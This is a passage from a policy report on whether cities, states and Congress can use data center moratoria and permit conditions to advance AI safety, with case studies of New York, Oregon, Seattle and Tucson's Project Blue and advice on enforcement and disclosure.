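The first item would create a general AI licence, which the United States lacks. The community veto would let a city council refuse a data center even where its zoning code now allows one by right.

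Passing those laws would not end the moratorium unless one of them expressly terminated it. Without that condition, a developer could argue in court that a milder law, such as the FRONTIER Act with its outside audits, had already met the requirements. The condition would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium in one sentence without passing any of the listed laws.

The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center and could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance with the moratorium and reporting rules. The bill does not specify which agencies' permits this covers. The Energy Department issues few of the permits that a data center on private land needs. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state or local officials to carry out a federal program. The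 construction ban would avoid that problem because it applies directly to companies. But the section containing the ban sets no fine, so the government would presumably have to ask a court to stop a company that built anyway.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Neither chamber had passed the bill by early December. On November 17, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass it (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). One of them, Jim McGovern, is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls what reaches the House floor. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.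 President Trump supports building more data centers, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also called for a moratorium in November and urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) links his position mostly to electricity costs. In February, he cosponsored a bill that would require data centers to supply their own power. He has also asked experts at a Senate hearing who is liable "when AI goes rogue". But a moratorium aimed at electricity bills could end once data centers paid for their own power, so Hawley may not support keeping one until the government reviews AI models.

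### Moratoria in New York, Oregon and Seattle

The table compares the federal bill with three moratoria that were in force in early December 2026.

| | Legal basis | What it stops | How long | Stated reasons | AI safety among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor's executive order | Discretionary state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more | Until a state study is complete, about a year | Grid costs, water, air, noise | No |
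| Oregon | Governor's instructions to state agencies | Deals involving state land, and new air and water pollution permits | Until July 1, 2027 | Water, energy, infrastructure, natural resources | No |
| Seattle | City zoning ordinance | Applications for data centers above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW) | One year | Utility rates, environment, infrastructure | No |
| Federal bill, not in force | Act of Congress | Construction and upgrades of AI data centers | Until Congress ends it | Dangers of AI, jobs, energy, environment | Yes |

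New York imposed the first statewide data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the state's environmental department must hold every application for a discretionary permit unless it had declared the application complete before that date. The order does not affect local permits or by-right state permits. If the 500-megawatt campus were in New York, the city could continue the rezoning, but the state would hold the air permit for the gas turbines.

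The order's main stated aim is to keep the cost of grid upgrades off ordinary customers' bills. Projects with almost 12 gigawatts of demand were waiting for a grid connection in May. Randolph (2026) reports in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* that the state study will cover energy, water, air pollution, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. The order exempts facilities used mainly for research or education, including Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for AI research at New York universities. Because it exempts AI research regardless of topic, the order was probably not meant to control dangerous AI.

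Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline, although Hochul has spoken of about a year. The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium in June, with a 20 MW threshold and separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, the law firm Hodgson Russ expected her to veto the bill by the end of the year. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reports that the bill was on its way to her desk on December 2.

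*Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, from the Oregon Governor's Office, acknowledges that the state has no authority to impose a general moratorium, so Governor Tina Kotek has used several smaller powers. In July, she canceled the sale of 32 acres of state land in Salem, where developers planned a $5 billion data center (Dake, 2026, *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center*). She then told every state agency to pause sales, leases, easements and similar requests for data center projects.

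The state has a strong legal position as a landowner, but developers can often avoid state land. OPB's *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026) reports that the county planner in Morrow County, where Amazon has invested, did not think any planned data center involved state land. On October 9, Kotek went further and told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving new air and water pollution permits for data centers. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) describes this as a statewide moratorium in practice. Data centers often need such permits, so the October instruction is much harder to avoid than the land pause.

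On June 9, the Seattle City Council voted 9 to 0 for *Ordinance 127447* (2026), a zoning moratorium on data centers that took effect immediately. Four companies had approached the city's electric utility about five data centers with a combined peak demand of 369 MW. The council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026) quotes the mayor's concerns about utility rates and the environment. GeekWire's *‘This is Seattle’s position on AI’* (2026) reports that about 30 smaller data centers already operate in the city and that each may still expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes.

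A moratorium that depends on a governor can also end quickly. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced one in September 2026, while running for re-election. He lost, and in November his office told the state's environmental commission to resume issuing permits. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium, so developers have about two months to get their permits before she takes office. Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, adds that an automated system kept issuing construction permits for a month after Abbott's announcement.

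### When a moratorium becomes a taking

A developer that cannot build may argue that the government has taken its property and owes it compensation. The main case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all construction on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. An earlier decision had held that the government must pay when it permanently removes all economic use of land, and landowners argued that the same rule should apply to a temporary ban for as long as it lasted.

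The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It reasoned that land regains its value when a moratorium ends, and that planners who feared having to pay for every delay might rush their decisions or give up on planning. It wrote, however, that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", though it accepted that 32 months could be reasonable for a difficult plan. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, saw little practical difference between a long temporary ban and a permanent one.

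Courts instead weigh the factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested, and the character of the government's action. If the developer in the 500-megawatt example had built nothing when the council imposed a one-year pause on data centers, the developer could still farm or sell the land, so a claim for compensation would probably fail.

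The federal bill is riskier because it would stop projects midway and has no end date. If a company had already spent $7.5 billion on equipment that loses value evenly over five years, it would lose about $1.5 billion for each year the equipment sat idle. Even if the company sued and won, the usual remedy would be compensation rather than permission to build.

### State limits and vested rights

State law is usually the tighter limit on a city. In Washington State, a zoning moratorium can last six months, or a year if the city has a work plan, which is why Seattle adopted a work plan. The city can renew the moratorium for six months at a time after a hearing and new findings. Oregon generally limits a local moratorium to 120 days before renewal, unless there is a shortage of public facilities such as water or sewers. In California, a city can impose a moratorium only with a four-fifths council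 vote and a finding of an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and the moratorium must end after two years. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that the state's planning law gave townships no power to impose a development moratorium.

These limits rule out most local moratoria that would last until Congress passes an AI safety law. A zoning moratorium is normally meant to give a city time to write its own land-use rules, but the city cannot complete a work plan that depends on Congress.

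State agencies also have deadlines for deciding on permits. Under the Clean Air Act, an agency must decide on a permit for a major new pollution source in an area with clean air within one year of receiving a complete application. Oregon's pause of less than nine months fits within that period, though a renewal might not. New York law also sets time limits for state environmental permits, and a developer could argue that a governor cannot suspend those limits by executive order.

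Some projects escape a moratorium because the developer already has a vested right, meaning a right to finish under the old rules. In most states, a developer gets this right only after receiving a valid permit and spending substantial money in reliance on it. Washington protects developers much earlier, once they file a complete building permit application. This encourages companies to file as soon as they hear that a moratorium is coming, so cities often adopt moratoriums as emergency measures. Digital Realty filed plans for a Seattle site 11 days before the vote, and GeekWire reported that officials or courts would probably have to decide whether the moratorium applied to it.

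Vested rights come mainly from state law, so they would not by themselves stop Congress from halting a project. The developer would have to rely on the Constitution instead.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

If a city adopts a moratorium because it fears advanced AI but cites only water and electricity, a state court may examine its motives more closely than the Supreme Court examined California's in *PG&E*. There, the Court accepted the state's economic reason for its nuclear moratorium without examining the state's actual motive, but the case was about preemption.

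Two Minnesota cases show that a good-faith study can help a moratorium survive in court. In *Medical Services v. City of Savage* (1992), a court struck down a moratorium because the city had used it to delay one unwanted medical waste facility. In *Pawn America v. City of St. Louis Park* (2010), the state's supreme court upheld a moratorium even though a single pawnshop had prompted it, because the city had authorized a good-faith study of its zoning rules.

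If a court finds bad faith, it can strike down the moratorium and order the city to process the application. In New York, a court can also require the city to apply the old rules if the developer would have received its permit without a deliberate delay. Federal agencies face a similar risk. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the government's explanation for it was contrived.

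Seattle Councilmember Debora Juarez said that she would halt AI and data center development entirely if she could, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026). A developer challenging the city's moratorium could quote her, but the moratorium would probably survive because she had one vote of nine and the 369 MW of proposals gave the council a real planning problem.

A city that openly gives AI safety as its reason avoids the accusation of pretext, but it must show that its zoning power covers AI safety. Congress and state legislatures have much wider powers and do not have to disguise the purpose. A state could pass a law stopping data centers until it had AI safety rules, unless federal law prevented it.

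A city can still use a moratorium to prepare for AI-related hazards at the site. A workable version could read:

> For 12 months, or until it adopts permanent zoning rules, whichever comes first, the city will not accept or process applications for data centers above 50 MW of facility power. During this period, staff will study fire risk, site security and the automated control of power and cooling equipment.

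By the end of the 12 months, the city could add security requirements supported by evidence to its zoning code. It should not replace the time limit with "until Congress requires AI models to pass safety tests".

### Whether a moratorium would make AI safer

Supporters see a moratorium as a source of bargaining power. A permit condition affects one developer, who may accept it, sue or build somewhere else. If all new construction depended on an AI safety law, every large developer would have a reason to help pass one. A planning department also would not have to judge whether a model is dangerous. The nuclear cases suggest that a local government may be freer to refuse a facility than to regulate what happens inside it.

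A moratorium's leverage depends on how much construction it delays. The Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. Yet most moratoria have had little effect. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an October 2026 audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that about 21 gigawatts of projects were in areas with moratoria but only 2.3 gigawatts were likely to face delays. Many moratoria did not cover the site or permit, or did not overlap with the construction schedule. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. The audit excluded the Texas pause and could not measure projects that developers never proposed.

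The bargaining power also depends on what would end the moratorium. New York's ends when the state completes a study of environmental effects. Its order also calls for guidance on agreements in which developers might pay for childcare, schools and local infrastructure. A developer that wants to build there has a reason to offer money or clean power, but not model testing. Of the four measures, only the federal bill would make AI companies' expansion depend on safety rules for their products.

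Critics answer that stopping construction is not the same as supervising companies. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Brookings Institution), Turner Lee and West discuss the need to hold companies accountable. Under a construction ban, companies could still train new models in the data centers they already operate, with no duty to test those models or protect their weights. At the end of 2026, those data centers would include sites of around a gigawatt. Companies could also train better models on the same hardware by improving their methods.

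Supporters can reply that the federal bill would require oversight before construction resumed, and that a delay has value in the meantime. At the ten-month doubling rate that Epoch AI found, a one-year freeze would leave the largest site at about 43 percent of the size it would otherwise have reached. The bill also prohibits upgrades to existing sites, though it does not define an upgrade. If replacing old chips with new ones counted, the ban would restrain existing sites much more.

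Developers may also build elsewhere, which would suit a city worried about its water but would not make a dangerous model safer. Seattle is also a weak place to apply pressure because its moratorium mainly affects companies other than Amazon and Microsoft. GeekWire's *‘This is Seattle’s position on AI’* reports a council member's point that Amazon's data centers cluster in Oregon and Microsoft's Washington sites are in Quincy.

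A national moratorium would stop developers from moving data center projects to other states, but not to other countries. The bill tries to discourage moves abroad by banning exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. No country was known to have laws matching the bill's full list, so the ban would initially cut off almost every ally as well as China. It might slow construction abroad, because many foreign data centers depend on American chips, but it would not cover equipment made entirely with foreign technology. It would also give other countries a reason to build their own chip industries.

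The bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down, but both said they would do so only if other countries slowed down too. The bill would stop American construction whatever other countries did. Supporters might answer that some country has to go first and that control over chips gives the United States unusual influence. No country has tried this, so there is no direct evidence of how others would respond.

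Opponents also point to the economic cost. Amazon warned that Oregon's permit pause put thousands of jobs at risk (McNamara, 2026, *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line*). The company has an interest in the outcome, and a pause of less than nine months may postpone many of those jobs rather than eliminate them. A national ban with no end date would be much more expensive. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real problem with electricity costs but that a national moratorium was a "blunt and economically costly response". He proposed that developers pay the extra costs of power and transmission instead. That would address Hawley's main complaint but not the danger of the models.

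The state and local moratoria could still help advocates of safety conditions, because officials are using the time to write permanent rules. Seattle's council expects new zoning legislation by early 2027. Oregon's data center committee is due to finish its recommendations by the end of 2026, and Kotek plans to introduce a bill based on them in the 2027 session. New York must take public comments and hold a hearing on its study. Advocates could ask all three to consider site security and AI control of dangerous equipment. In Oregon, they could also ask legislators to give a state agency express authority over model testing, because cities cannot give themselves that authority.

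## Enforcing a condition and judging its effect

Once the 500-megawatt campus is running, the city has to check whether the developer is obeying its permit and enforce the permit if it isn't.

### Inspections and records

Each agency normally inspects only its own subject. City officers check zoning and building rules, the fire department looks at fuel and emergency access, and state environmental staff check engines and discharges. None of them is likely to employ anyone who can judge whether model weights are secure. Cities can struggle to enforce even more ordinary rules. In August 2026, Tucson's city manager told the council that the city was not equipped to monitor data center developers, but that it could become equipped and could consider making operators pay for the monitoring, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council approves regulations on large-scale data centers* (2026).

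An inspector also needs a right to enter. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), a warehouse owner refused to admit a fire inspector, and the Supreme Court held that the city needed a warrant to enter the private parts of a business without consent. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because a hotel had no chance to seek a neutral review before facing a penalty. A permit should therefore include the developer's consent to inspections on reasonable notice, list the records an inspector may see, and allow a few days for objections. For a security condition, the records would be the tenant list, the assessor's letter, the incident log and the log of who has had access to the weights.

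### Fines, orders and lawsuits

Fines are the usual first remedy. The City of Tucson's *Ordinance No. 12188* (2025), which covers large water users, has an unusually detailed scale. The maximum fine is 200 percent of the monthly charges for the water used in breach of the rules for a first violation, and 2,000 percent for a fourth violation or one that lasts more than three years. If a customer takes 3,000 units (of 748 gallons each) too many in a month, at an assumed price of $5 a unit, the excess water costs $15,000 and the maximum fine is $30,000 the first time and $300,000 the fourth. Both fines are less than the 500-megawatt campus costs in an hour.

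To deter a breach, a fine has to cost the developer more than complying would, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices the breach. It doesn't have to be large enough to hurt the whole company. A fine of $50,000 a week would probably get an overdue assessor's letter delivered, but it would not stop a training run that the developer expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars.

A stop-work order halts construction, usually without a judge, so it is most useful while the developer is still hurrying to open. The AI Now Institute's *Pre-Approval Transparency Mechanisms* advises cities to reserve the right to revoke the permit or withdraw the certificate of occupancy, which allows people to use a building. It adds that a city may have to amend its code to raise the maximum fine and should check whether withdrawing the certificate is legal. Disconnecting a utility needs its own legal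 basis. Tucson's ordinance provides one for water by letting the utility suspend service or, after a second violation, install a flow restrictor at the customer's expense.

If the duty is in a development agreement, the city can sue for breach of contract. A judge may order the developer to perform. Damages are a poor remedy because the city would struggle to prove how much it lost from a skipped model test. The agreement can set the amount of damages in advance, and courts usually enforce that amount if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment.

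### Why revocation is hard

Courts often treat a permit as property once the developer has relied on it. The city then has to give notice, hold a hearing and prove that the developer breached the condition. The developer can ask a court to suspend the city's decision during an appeal.

Judges may also compare the harm with the investment. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that a cement plant was a nuisance to its neighbors, but let it keep running if it paid them $185,000 for permanent damage. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The case did not involve a permit, but a developer with a $15 billion campus would similarly compare its investment with the harm from a missing report.

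Courts do sometimes enforce the rules regardless of cost. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the same court let the city revoke part of a permit it had issued by mistake, and the developer eventually had to remove the top 12 floors of a 31-story tower. A breach of a duty to protect model weights would be far easier to dispute than a violation that can be confirmed by counting floors.

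The city may also depend on the campus for taxes, which would discourage it from enforcing a condition. Regulators in Memphis and Southaven issued xAI permits for turbines it was already operating, and a city would probably be just as reluctant to close a working data center over its paperwork.

A smaller remedy that the city would use is more useful than a right to revoke the permit. Large campuses open in phases, so the permit could forbid the developer to power up the second building until the assessor has approved the first. The developer could also give the city a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on demand, so the city can collect a penalty without suing first.

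### How a condition can fail

The permit holder may not control the models. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene and Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle site that it built for Anthropic. A permit issued to the owner does not automatically bind the company that rents the machines, so an assessor might ask for the access log for the model weights and find that the owner does not have one. The permit can require every lease to include the safety condition and to let the city enforce it against the tenant. The AI Now Institute points out that some data center developers apply before they have tenants, so the requirement has to cover future leases too.

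A condition on models trained at the site also misses models that were trained elsewhere and only run there. An inspector could find these by comparing a list of the weights on site with the training logs. Extending the condition to every model run or stored at the site, as Executive Order 14141 did, would cover them, but a city would have more trouble defending the broader condition.

Developers can also split training between sites, as Google did in 2023 when it trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. If a permit capped each run at 10²⁶ operations, a developer could do a run three times that size by assigning 0.75 × 10²⁶ to each of four campuses, and the logs at every campus would show compliance. Heavy, regular traffic on the fiber between the sites might reveal the run, as might power demand that rose and fell together, but a city has no access to a meter in another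 state. Tucson had a smaller version of this problem, in which all the meters belonged to its own utility. A large water user could stay under the threshold by dividing its service among several meters. The council closed that loophole in September 2026, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Tucson council lowers water-use trigger for big users in 4-3 vote* (2026).

If the agency's staff cannot judge a model evaluation, the developer will appear to be complying because its reports arrive on time and nobody sends them back. One safeguard is to have a second evaluator repeat a random part of the test each year. The developer should pay for this, but the city should choose the evaluator, since one that relies on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

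Secrecy can hide any of these problems. A developer may claim that its tenants' names, chip counts or test results are trade secrets, and officials may have signed a nondisclosure agreement before the public hears about the project. The signs of secrecy are blacked-out pages in the permit file and an inspector who is not allowed to know who occupies the building.

### Tucson's Project Blue

Project Blue is a data center campus that Beale Infrastructure is building on 290 acres just outside Tucson, Arizona. In 2023, Pima County signed an agreement to keep Amazon Web Services' role secret for five years or until the project was complete, whichever came first. AZ Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025) reports that the county promised not to tell its own staff who the final user was unless the law required it. If anyone filed a public-records request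 for the information, the company would get ten days' notice so it could ask a court to block the release.

The county supervisors approved the rezoning and agreed to sell Beale the land. Beale also wanted the city to annex the site, because it needed city water for cooling. Beale planned to use drinking-quality water for two years and then reclaimed water from an 18-mile pipeline it would build at its own expense, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The campus would have been the largest customer of both the city's water utility and Tucson Electric Power.

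On August 6, 2025, the Tucson city council unanimously rejected Project Blue. The City of Tucson's *Motions Adopted Under Aug. 6, 2025, Study Session Item 8/Project Blue* (2025) ended negotiations, canceled the annexation hearing and started work on separate rules for large water users and data center zoning.

The council adopted the water ordinance 13 days later. It applies to new customers that expect to average at least 10,000 units (about 7.5 million gallons) a month. These customers need the council's approval for a conservation plan, which then becomes a binding contract. They may not exceed their approved water use by more than 20 percent in any year. The application and plan are public records.

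By then Beale was looking for a way to proceed without the city. In September, it announced a sealed, air-cooled system that would use no water for cooling after the first filling. The land contract made annexation a condition of the sale, but Beale told the county that only Beale could waive that condition. Beale had done so by December, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Supervisor Matt Heinz thought only criminal or fraudulent conduct would now justify stopping the sale. Opponents thought the county should refuse to close, even if that meant a lawsuit.

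Amazon withdrew from Project Blue after the change to air cooling. Heinz did not know who would replace it and said this was "not really the role of the county", according to KGUN 9's *Amazon Web Services no longer attached to Project Blue*. A county safety condition written around Amazon's models would have named the wrong company before construction began.

The Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, approved the power agreement by four votes to one on December 3, 2025. The agreement covers 286 MW, according to AZBEX's *AG Appeals Project Blue Energy Agreement Approval*, and includes minimum bills and termination penalties. Attorney General Kris Mayes asked for a rehearing, but the commission let the 20-day deadline pass, which counted as a refusal. She then went to court, arguing that the agreement unlawfully lets the utility and Beale set rates between themselves.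 According to her office's *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*, she asked the court to send the case back so that the commission can remove that clause. A win for her therefore might not stop the project. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

Pima County got some of Beale's promises in writing. In a renewed agreement in December 2025, Beale committed to closed-loop air cooling and to securing water rights through the state, the Arizona Daily Star reported. By contrast, SpaceX will not commit in writing to renewable energy for a data center it plans near Willcox, Arizona, Davis reports in *Utility CEO*.

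The campus still needed some water, and in 2026 the state approved two wells for a company called Bobcat Tucson Water. Arizona lets the owners of certain old groundwater rights sell them to a buyer who will pump from a new well in the same area. The state checks that the rights are valid and that the new well won't damage existing ones, but it does not weigh the merits of the project. The permits allow about 31 million gallons a year, more than four times what Beale expects to use. Even the full amount averages only about 3,500 units a month, so the ordinance that the council rushed through because of Project Blue would not have covered the air-cooled version, even inside the city.

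The council's refusal led to one small enforcement action. In April 2026, the city discovered that Beale's contractor had obtained a portable meter from Tucson Water and hauled about 650,000 gallons (two acre-feet) of water to the site. According to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center*, the city revoked the meter and asked Beale to replace the water, and Beale replied that the city had issued the permit in the normal course of business. The council's decision had apparently not reached the staff who issue meters. In May, the county cited the contractor for dust, which the contractor blamed on the loss of the meter, and threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day.

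Since September 4, 2026, the City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* have required every large data center to go to a council vote and disclose its energy mix. The council also lowered the water threshold to 8,500 units a month, although residents had asked for 2,500 (Casanova, 2026, *Tucson City Council tightens large water user rules slightly as residents push*). A speaker at the hearing said that nobody had applied at the old threshold in its first year, so the ordinance's penalties for new users remain largely untested.

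Beale once planned to start operating in 2027. It now says the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028, according to *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026). The council's refusal kept the campus off city water, forced a redesign and probably helped drive away the first tenant. But the refusal could not stop the project, because the county controlled the land and two state agencies controlled the power and the wells. If the council had instead demanded model testing in return for water, Beale could have avoided the testing in the same way, by doing without city water.

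### What permits already reveal

Even without safety conditions, approvals help outsiders monitor AI companies. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. It estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent.

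Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this works. Analysts find the cooling units in an image, count the fans and measure them. A statistical model based on hundreds of cooling products converts those figures into the amount of heat each unit can remove. The next step is a simple formula:

> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling units also remove from lighting and power supplies. The analysts can estimate the number of chips from IT power if they know or can infer which type the owner is installing. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit document gave almost the same capacity.

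Permits also give details that satellite images cannot. An air permit usually lists the number and size of the backup generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, and an application may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. For Stargate in Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources that put each building's facility power at 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

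An estimate can be off by more than the usual factor of 1.4 when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the method doesn't work on them.

The method is still accurate enough to detect a large understatement. If Epoch AI estimated that the 500-megawatt campus had 380 MW of IT power, the true figure would be unlikely to fall below about 270 MW. The city would then have reason to question a developer that had declared 200 MW, but a false declaration of 300 MW would probably go undetected. The images cannot show which models are running, and Epoch AI often cannot find out who is using a site or how much of it they use, because the rental deals are secret.

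### Disclosure is the most achievable gain

A city can fill that gap by requiring developers to name their tenants. Disclosure of basic facts about the site is the easiest safety condition to get and to keep, because it costs the developer little and the city can justify it on ordinary local grounds. The agency does not need to understand AI, because researchers and journalists elsewhere will read what it publishes. The information also keeps some of its value if the company trains its models in another state, since estimating a company's total computing capacity means adding up many sites.

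In September 2025, Pima County's supervisors decided that the public must learn the details of a project, including the end user, 90 days before a board vote. Heinz told the Arizona Daily Star that a secret agreement like the one with Amazon "can't happen again". But Amazon left after the supervisors had approved the rezoning and the sale. A rule that applies only before a vote would not reveal the next tenant, so the duty to disclose has to continue for as long as the site operates.

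Besides the names, a useful disclosure term would cover the IT power of each building as it opens, the backup generation, and whether the yearly security letter has arrived. The city can justify requiring the power figures because they relate to noise, heat and fire risk. Researchers would learn more from the number and type of chips, but those figures have a weaker link to land use and might have to go into a development agreement.

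Disclosure can tell a city which company is training a model, but it doesn't let the city prevent the model's release. It is still useful because legislators who later want to regulate frontier AI will need to know where it is and who controls it. More ambitious conditions would probably fail in court or move the training elsewhere.

### A checklist for a proposed condition

A condition that fails the first test should stay out of the permit. One that fails only the last test may still be worth including because it benefits the neighbors, but it will do little to reduce the wider risks of AI.

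1. Which legal power does the agency rely on? The drafter should be able to cite the section of the statute or code, and should check that no state or federal law bars local rules on the subject.
2. What harm would the condition reduce, and who would suffer it? "AI risk" is not an answer. A fire in the fuel store or the theft of weights from the building is.
3. What must the permit holder do, by what date, and what record would prove it? A duty to deliver an assessor's letter by March 1 each year passes. A duty to operate AI responsibly does not.
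4. Who will check, and would that person recognize a bad result? The condition should say who chooses the checker and who pays, and it should bind the tenant that holds the records.
5. What happens after the first breach, and would the agency really do it to a campus that cost billions? If the only remedy is revocation, the answer is probably no.
6. How would the developer get around it? It might change its cooling, find another supplier, split a training run or move to the next county. If the danger would be just as great after the move, the condition needs to come from a state legislature or Congress.
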